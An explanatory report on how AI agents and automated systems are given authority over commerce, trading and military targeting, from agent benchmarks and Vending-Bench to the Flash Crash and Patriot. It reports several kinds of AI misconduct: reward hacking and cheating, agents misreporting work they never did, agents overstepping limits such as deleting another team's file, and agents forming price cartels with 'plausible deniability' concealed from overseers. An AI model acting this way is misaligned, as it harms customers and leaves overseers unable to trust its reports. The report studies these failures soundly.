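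Some of the failures seem to happen because agents act too early. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in company settings, nearly all agents looked something up before acting, but many acted before they had learned whether they were allowed to. When the action was forbidden, agents did harm before they had enough evidence in 32.8% of runs overall, compared with 7.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Once they had the evidence, the four strongest configurations decided correctly at least 97% of the time. The Doubao-Seed models did so only 55% to 60% of the time, so checking first is not enough for every model.

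### What users complain about

Everyday users describe a wider range of failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many of them about programming. With a language model they picked out 4,367 posts in which an agent had carried out delegated work in a way its user did not expect. They left out plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. The posts described 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories and seven groups:

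| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on long after it has stopped making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an explicit instruction or departs from an approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports updating a file that it never changed |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It changes things outside the task or takes a serious step without asking |
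| Social norms | 6.8% | It states a wrong answer with great confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It gives out customers' names and reservations |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It marks support requests as resolved to improve its score |

Yue's case would fit under adherence as well as autonomy boundaries, so the 15.7% figure understates how often people complain about agents exceeding their authority. The autonomy group also includes complaints about the opposite failure, where agents keep asking for permission they already have.

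These shares show what people post about, which is a poor guide to what happens to them. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of them could describe a specific failure of this kind. Each user then read short scenarios about five of the categories and said whether they had experienced them. A failure's frequency in the survey had almost no relation to its frequency on Reddit. For instance, excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

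The participants' most common long-term remedy for such failures was changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their proposals. People who had experienced a failure were less likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions than people who had only imagined one, so they relied more on checking the work themselves and on rules like the one that had not worked for Yue.

### Cheating and overstepping

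An agent can stay within its authority and still fail its user by cheating, which means passing the check on its work without properly doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates for other models on the tracker, ranging from 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. The margins of error are wide, at 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, though the gap between the best and worst models is clear.

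Suppose the office judges its invoicing agent by how many invoices it closes. The agent cheats if it closes unpaid invoices, even though it has the authority to close invoices. If it collects payments honestly but threatens a late payer with a lawsuit, it exceeds its authority without cheating. Gray Swan's measure covers some of both kinds of behavior, because it includes crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

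The two measures can rank models differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst cheating score, but in the tests by Zhang and colleagues it overstepped in just under 20% of runs, less often than GLM 5.3. The choice of scenarios may explain part of this difference, but deployers still cannot rely on an agent's cheating score to predict whether it will respect the limits of its task.

### From small oversteps to loss of control

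None of these failures comes close to loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* describes it. Yue stopped her agent the same day, and PocketOS got its data back. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated nearly 79% of them as harmless or recoverable, 17.1% as costly to repair and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. The failures also look visible because people only report the ones they notice.

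For the same reason, the collection cannot show how many failures go unnoticed. Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues expected more severe kinds of failure to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. They rated agents bypassing security controls as the most severe, and only 5 of the 17 people asked knew they had experienced this. Many of these ratings concern imagined events, and people who had experienced a failure rated it less severe and easier to notice than people who only found it plausible. This could be because real failures are milder than people fear, but it could equally be because people remember the ones they caught.

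Failures can also spread from one agent to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat offered little protection, because 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. Even without an example to copy, a third of agents cheated in the first round when they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Still, an office whose twenty agents read one another's records has reason to check all of them when one takes a bad shortcut.

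The best ground for optimism is that newer models do much better. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. But people tend to give better agents more to do, so a falling failure rate does not by itself mean less damage. The expected harm is

failure rate × number of actions × loss per failure

With invented numbers, the office's purchasing agent might develop like this:

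| Agent | Failure rate | Actions a year | Loss per failure | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 1% | 10,000 | $50 | $5,000 |
| New agent, same work | 0.1% | 10,000 | $50 | $500 |
| New agent, wider authority | 0.1% | 60,000 | $200 | $12,000 |

The new agent fails one-tenth as often per action, but its wider authority leads it to take six times as many actions, so failures fall from 100 a year to 60. Each failure now causes four times the loss, so total harm more than doubles. Harm would have fallen only if the failure rate had dropped by a factor of more than 24.

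The office may still be right to make the change. If each action saves $3 of staff time, the yearly gain net of harm rises from $25,000 to $168,000, so more total harm doesn't prove that an agent has too much authority. The calculation works less well when a single failure could ruin the office, and it leaves out whether the office could still take the work back.

How often an agent fails depends largely on the model's developer, but the deployer has more direct influence over how much damage each failure does. If the key that the PocketOS agent found had worked only for web domains, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

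## Economic decisions: trading, pricing and purchasing

An office can limit an agent's authority over money by capping its card. Suppose the sixty-person office lets its purchasing agent spend up to $500 per order. One Friday evening, a fault makes the agent order the same $40 box of paper every minute. Each order is well under the cap and looks like any other order for paper, but by Sunday evening the agent has spent $115,200. A $10,000 monthly limit on the card would have stopped it after 250 orders, in a little over four hours.

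A manager who checked any one of those orders would have approved it, because only their total was harmful. This problem has the longest history in financial markets, where trading programs were placing orders long before anyone built an agent on a language model. Those programs follow much narrower rules than such agents do, but they have the same kind of decision right.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

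The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. The company's previous sale on this scale had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

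Trading volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade extremely fast and rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts. Once they had bought about 3,300, they began selling, often to one another. For every 10,000 contracts they traded with one another in a minute, the fund's program aimed to sell another 900, even though no new buyer had arrived. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped 1.7% in about the same time, and the standing orders to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

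At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. No person could have worked out what was happening in five seconds, so the pause presumably helped by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another. The fund's program kept selling for about six minutes while prices rose.

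Pauses made matters worse in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check the situation. Staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares. Each firm had good reason to stop, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Sell orders were then matched with placeholder offers to buy that nobody had expected to be used, and some shares sold for a penny.

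No overseer could have predicted the crash from one system's records, because the fund's program was doing what its users had set it to do. The exchange could stop the fall because every E-Mini order passed through it. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their levels before the fall. Trades at less extreme prices stood, and many firms complained that the process was not transparent.

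Explaining the crash took much longer than stopping it. The regulators' preliminary findings came out nearly two weeks later and drew on records of over 19 billion shares, with quotes for every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). They released their main report on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*), and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported some of the industry's doubts about it. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. The regulators' explanation did not include this possible cause.

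### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the software of a single firm, Knight Capital, disturbed the market. Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm was preparing its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, for a new type of order. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

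The eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out smaller orders to fill them long after they were filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, averaging roughly 100 shares per trade. Each trade would have looked ordinary to a reviewer, but together they left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Knight lost over $460 million.

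Knight's staff had several chances to see the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed these as alarms and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff noticed a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Exceeding the limit did not block any orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed the limit nor raised an alarm when the account passed it. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

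Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading, losing an average of about $10 million a minute. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have lost Knight some business that morning, but far less money.

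The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few of the stocks, and Knight had to absorb the rest of the loss. It nearly went bankrupt, and it merged with another trading firm the following year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight had reviewed its controls under this rule but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk traded on test data by mistake. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

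### High prices without an agreement

Knight's failure was obvious within the hour, but pricing software may harm customers without anything visibly going wrong.

Suppose two stationery suppliers each earn $100 a day at competitive prices and $150 a day if both charge more. A supplier that undercuts the high price earns $200 that day. If the other responds with low prices for the next three days, the undercutter gains $50 on the first day and loses $150 over the next three. Two pricing programs that have both learned this response will therefore keep prices high, even if the suppliers have never been in contact. The office's manager sees two similar prices, as she would if the suppliers were competing.

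Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates, Q, of the long-run profit from charging price p after the previous round's prices, s. After every round it updates one entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

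Here α is how fast the program learns and δ is the weight it gives to future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. The formula does not refer to a competitor's profit or to any agreement.

In the main example, each unit cost 1 to make. Competing firms would charge about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.92. Calvano and his co-authors measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

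Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Two competing programs typically reached a Δ of 70% to 90%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and over the next few rounds both returned to high prices. The programs had therefore learned to punish price cuts rather than simply failed to learn to compete. But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a stable market, and few real markets stay the same for that long.

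German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu used abrupt changes in pricing to infer which stations had adopted the software. Profit margins rose by about 9% after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The increase started about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn.

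The researchers could not observe adoption directly, so they may have misclassified some stations. But if the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

Pricing agents built on language models seem to need much less time. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that such agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Concern about starting a price war contributed to this, and small, harmless-looking changes in the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. A manager who rewords one sentence could therefore unknowingly raise prices for thousands of customers. In a simulation described in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the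 market between them.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls such outcomes autonomous algorithmic collusion, because no person designed the software to collude. The seller could see the high margins and lower its prices, but it has little reason to. In the earlier model of reviews, its share of the loss would be negative, because it profits from the error.

### Agents that email their competitors

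Language models can also collude openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, built Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents manage competing vending machines and can email one another. The company tells the agents that after a year it will shut down all but the most profitable.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five runs against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that its rate of collusion was still more than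 double Opus 4.8's after adjusting for the number of emails.

Fable 5's written reasoning worried the testers more than the cartels did. The model wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it pursued price-fixing as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". An overseer who read only the resulting email might have found nothing wrong with it. The model also wrote that its customers were not real, which could explain some of its behaviour, but it still refused to commit insurance fraud in the simulation. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoided the offences that were easiest to detect rather than the most harmful ones, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

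Fable 5 colluded but still finished behind both rivals. Behaviour has not changed steadily from one model to the next. Two weeks before the Fable 5 results, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels than with earlier Claude models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the later Claude Opus 5 wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but went on to propose price floors. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, invented rival quotes to use against suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds.

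Customers may gain little when an agent breaks a price-fixing agreement. In a July 2026 simulation that Reece (2026) recounts, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. At that point the betrayal had saved customers one cent per drink, and the price was still well above the $1.50 the drinks had cost.

These simulations reward profit with survival and involve few runs, so they can't show how often agents in real businesses would fix prices. They do suggest that agents that email their competitors are, in one respect, easier to investigate than Q-learning programs, which leave a table of numbers. The emails are written evidence of an agreement, as long as someone keeps and reads them.

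### Agents that run shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs have tested agents in small real businesses since 2025. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that the company would not hire Claudius.

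Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a shop that performed much better. Newer models, access to purchase costs and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, who had to approve financial decisions. Cash refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which meant giving up the full price of an item.

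Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed locking in a January price for 400 pounds of onions, both agents were ready to sign. An employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another employee convinced Claudius that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control.

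They could do so because the stakes were low and they had kept some decisions for people. Employees could read many of the conversations on the office's messaging system, and Claudius could not make payments itself, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar shop, the agents still ended up with a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

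By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven office vending machines run by agents that made all the business decisions, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager, a starting budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. Andon Labs would presumably still owe rent under the lease if it replaced the manager, which it could do in an afternoon.

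### Agents on both sides of a deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when agents represent buyers as well as sellers. Claude interviewed 69 employees about things they wanted to sell or buy, and agents then negotiated for them without asking anyone to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Of the employees asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

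Anthropic secretly ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of these runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another run. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

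Participants did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The participants were volunteers from one company trading mostly cheap items, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other markets. If it did, an office with the weaker agent would overpay by about 12%, or $24,000 on yearly spending of $200,000. The office's manager could inspect every purchase and still find each price reasonable. Anthropic detected the gap only because it could compare the same items across several versions of the market, which no ordinary buyer can do.

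### Payments with built-in limits

Companies are already building the tools for such commerce. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites an Anthropic blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents, and several payment systems now let software make payments.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, relies on mandates that the user signs digitally. A user who is present signs for the exact goods and price. A user who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for under $200, and the agent may buy anything that meets them. In a dispute, the bank and the seller can compare the purchase with the mandate. That same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced a system that gives the agent a payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount.

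These designs bring an agent's permissions closer to its intended authority. They would contain the damage from an agent that ordered paper all weekend, if the limit covered all its orders together. The office that overpays by 12% would still overpay, because each purchase would comply with the agent's mandate.

Other systems make payments harder to reverse. With x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, software can pay for online services in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. No bank can take the money back, which benefits sellers but means that a deployer whose agent paid the wrong party would have to ask that party for a refund.

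### Why the stock market could recover

The stock market's history is also evidence against the argument that delegation leads to loss of control. Automated trading brought benefits. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, which advised both regulators after the crash, concluded that the changes in markets had increased competition and lowered transaction costs but also made markets fragile in volatile periods.

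Regulators responded quickly. Later in May 2010, the SEC told Congress it was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. On 10 June it approved the first of these circuit breakers, which stopped trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. In September it extended them to more stocks and approved clearer rules for cancelling trades. In November it adopted the rule that Knight later broke.

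These fixes later had to be revised. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 trading pauses added to the confusion, and the exchanges later changed how trading restarts. But when share prices collapsed in March 2020, separate circuit breakers for the whole market stopped trading on four days, and it resumed each time. People could still interrupt the trading programs without going back to placing every order by hand.

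Several features of the stock market made this possible, and purchases by AI agents have them only in part:

| Feature | Share trading | Purchases by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can pause everyone | An exchange can halt a stock across the market | A bank can block a card, but nobody can pause every website and inbox an agent uses |
| Complete records | Regulators can obtain orders and trades with precise times | The seller, the payment company and the agent's provider each hold part of the record |
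| Cancellable trades | Exchanges can undo clearly mistaken trades under common rules | Refunds and card disputes cover some purchases, but not a signed lease or most stablecoin payments |
| A firm that answers for the order | A registered broker must control its access to the market | The deployer usually has to pay, but need not prove that it has any controls |

Nearly every US state has adopted a law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it, so Anthropic overstates the last difference when it writes in its account of Project Deal that legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet". Under these laws, an office would generally have to pay for what its agent ordered, which gives it a reason to set limits. Knight had an even stronger reason but still failed to connect its limits to its orders.

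An agent's mistaken purchases are often easier to correct than its mistaken share trades. A supplier takes hours or days to ship a chair, so the office can often cancel the order, and one office's mistake does not change the price of chairs everywhere within seconds. Mistakes are harder to correct if thousands of agents built on the same model make the same one at once, or if agents buy digital services that sellers deliver immediately.

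None of this would have helped the drivers who paid more for petrol in Germany. Circuit breakers react to sudden price changes, and those prices rose gradually and then stayed high. Researchers could find the increase because German law requires petrol stations to report every price change to a public authority. Stationery suppliers have no such duty, so the records might be too incomplete for anyone to find a similar increase in the office's costs.

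## Military decisions: targeting and the use of force

Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash, but a missile strike cannot be undone, so armed forces have to find their mistakes before they fire. Much of what they have delegated to software comes before that point, when someone has to find a possible target, identify it and decide whether to attack.

Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Suppose a headquarters is looking for mobile missile launchers, and one of its drones films a covered truck behind a warehouse. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington think tank, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describe systems that already do parts of this work:

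| Step | What happens to the truck | What existing systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software picks it out of hours of video | Ukraine's Delta combines drone video with satellite images, sound sensors and reports that civilians send to chatbots |
| Identification | Software labels it a probable launcher | Ukrainian drones routinely use software that recognises types of target |
| Recommendation | Software ranks it third on the day's target list | The Pentagon's Maven Smart System supports intelligence work and targeting |
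| Approval | An officer reads the entry and approves a strike | A person usually keeps this step |
| Strike | The drone loses its radio link and steers itself to the truck | In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose the targets, but the drones could carry on without a signal |

Some weapons may attack without human approval. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can choose and attack targets without an operator. It is unclear how far Russia relies on this capability. The CSIS paper states in one place that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

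Armed forces have practical reasons to automate more of the targeting chain. One is staffing, since a strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and the commander who decides. Another is jamming, because an operator cannot approve a strike once the drone has lost its radio link. A third is the fear of falling behind. CSIS argues that the United States cannot learn as much by deliberating as Russia learns in combat.

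### Approval without real authority

The Pentagon defines a drone as semi-autonomous if a person selects the targets it strikes. But an officer who selects a truck as a target may have no information about it except from the software that proposed it.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal authority, but her real authority depends on E, the chance that she finds out for herself what the truck is. A second drone could take a closer look in 15 minutes, but the truck may leave in five. Refusing is also risky, because the truck may be a launcher and may fire. The more urgent the decision, the closer E gets to zero, and the more she has to rely on the label on her screen.

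Extra time does not help an officer much if she has no source of information beyond what the software used. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, six because of old records and four because the software misread new images. If she studies every image but relies on the same records, she can prevent at most four mistakes.

The United States used AI on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams presumably worked in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. The article does not establish that AI chose the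 school, and a person using the same data could have made the same mistake.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. That statement establishes who has formal authority, but not how long the operators had for each target or whether they could check it against other information.

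The most detailed allegations about how little time people spend reviewing each target concern Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to be militants. According to these officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and the army knew from a sample that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, but the army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths.

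The Israeli army disputed the account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Outsiders cannot confirm the anonymous officers' claims or the army's reply. In both versions a person approves the strike, so the dispute is about whether that person actually checked the target.

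### Patriot and the Vincennes

Patriot, an American air-defence system, is much better documented. According to MIT Technology Review, its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computers classify them and display them as icons. Operators can order each launch themselves or let the system fire automatically.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider airspace picture that other units had.

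On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the launchers to be made ready but had not given an order to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired once they were ready. Nobody approved this launch, whereas a crew had approved the earlier one, but in both cases people relied on a wrong classification.

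The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched only a few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot batteries. Radars therefore observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations and the software misclassified one in a million, it would have labelled two friendly aircraft as threats.

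The board called for crews to have more control over what Patriot fired at. SpaceNews reported that the board also blamed poorly performing identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the identification problem was already known, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

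Friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, or two aircraft among 11 targets, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The other nine targets were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and Patriot destroyed all of them, according to *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. The Army general who requested the laboratory's study worried that crews lacked vigilance and trusted automation uncritically. After the shootdowns, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to the newsletter Trench Art. That was sensible with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, but a large missile attack would give them good reason to switch it back on.

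Human crews also make such mistakes without being misled by software. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an attack from the air. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and this expectation had led them to distort the data unconsciously.

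Having a human in the loop prevented neither disaster. The Patriot crew believed a wrong classification, and the Vincennes crew misread correct data. Full automation might not have spared the airliner either, because Aegis had not identified it as a civilian aircraft. Both crews had very little time, and nobody with a better view of the airspace corrected them.

### Who trusts the machine too much?

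*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias on a similar task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. The difficulty of the task and the way the researchers described the AI also affected how readily participants changed their answers. A short course on AI could therefore make an operator more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, although the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

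The participants were members of the public, and soldiers may behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with a group from the US Military Academy at West Point, and found that the military group judged AI more accurately and was less prone to automation bias. This is the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and it weakens the claim that soldiers will accept whatever a system proposes. However, the experiment tested individuals, and the paper notes that other risks come from decisions higher up, such as a command's choice to rely on a system. Even an officer with excellent judgement has little time to use it if her superiors expect a decision every 20 seconds.

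### The American rules

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the directive does not define what is appropriate. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

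The directive does not require a human in the loop, although the Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS also cited it as evidence that there always is one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the 2023 revision kept this approach. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, who can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. As of 2019, no weapon had needed such a review, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

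On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition covers watching a system, stopping it and perhaps undoing what it did, but not understanding its choices. An officer could watch every strike on a screen and be able to halt them all without knowing why the software chose its targets.

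A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would set more detailed rules for autonomous weapons. Operators would need a way to intervene or shut the weapons down, and the weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the same committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and that the House version is less specific.

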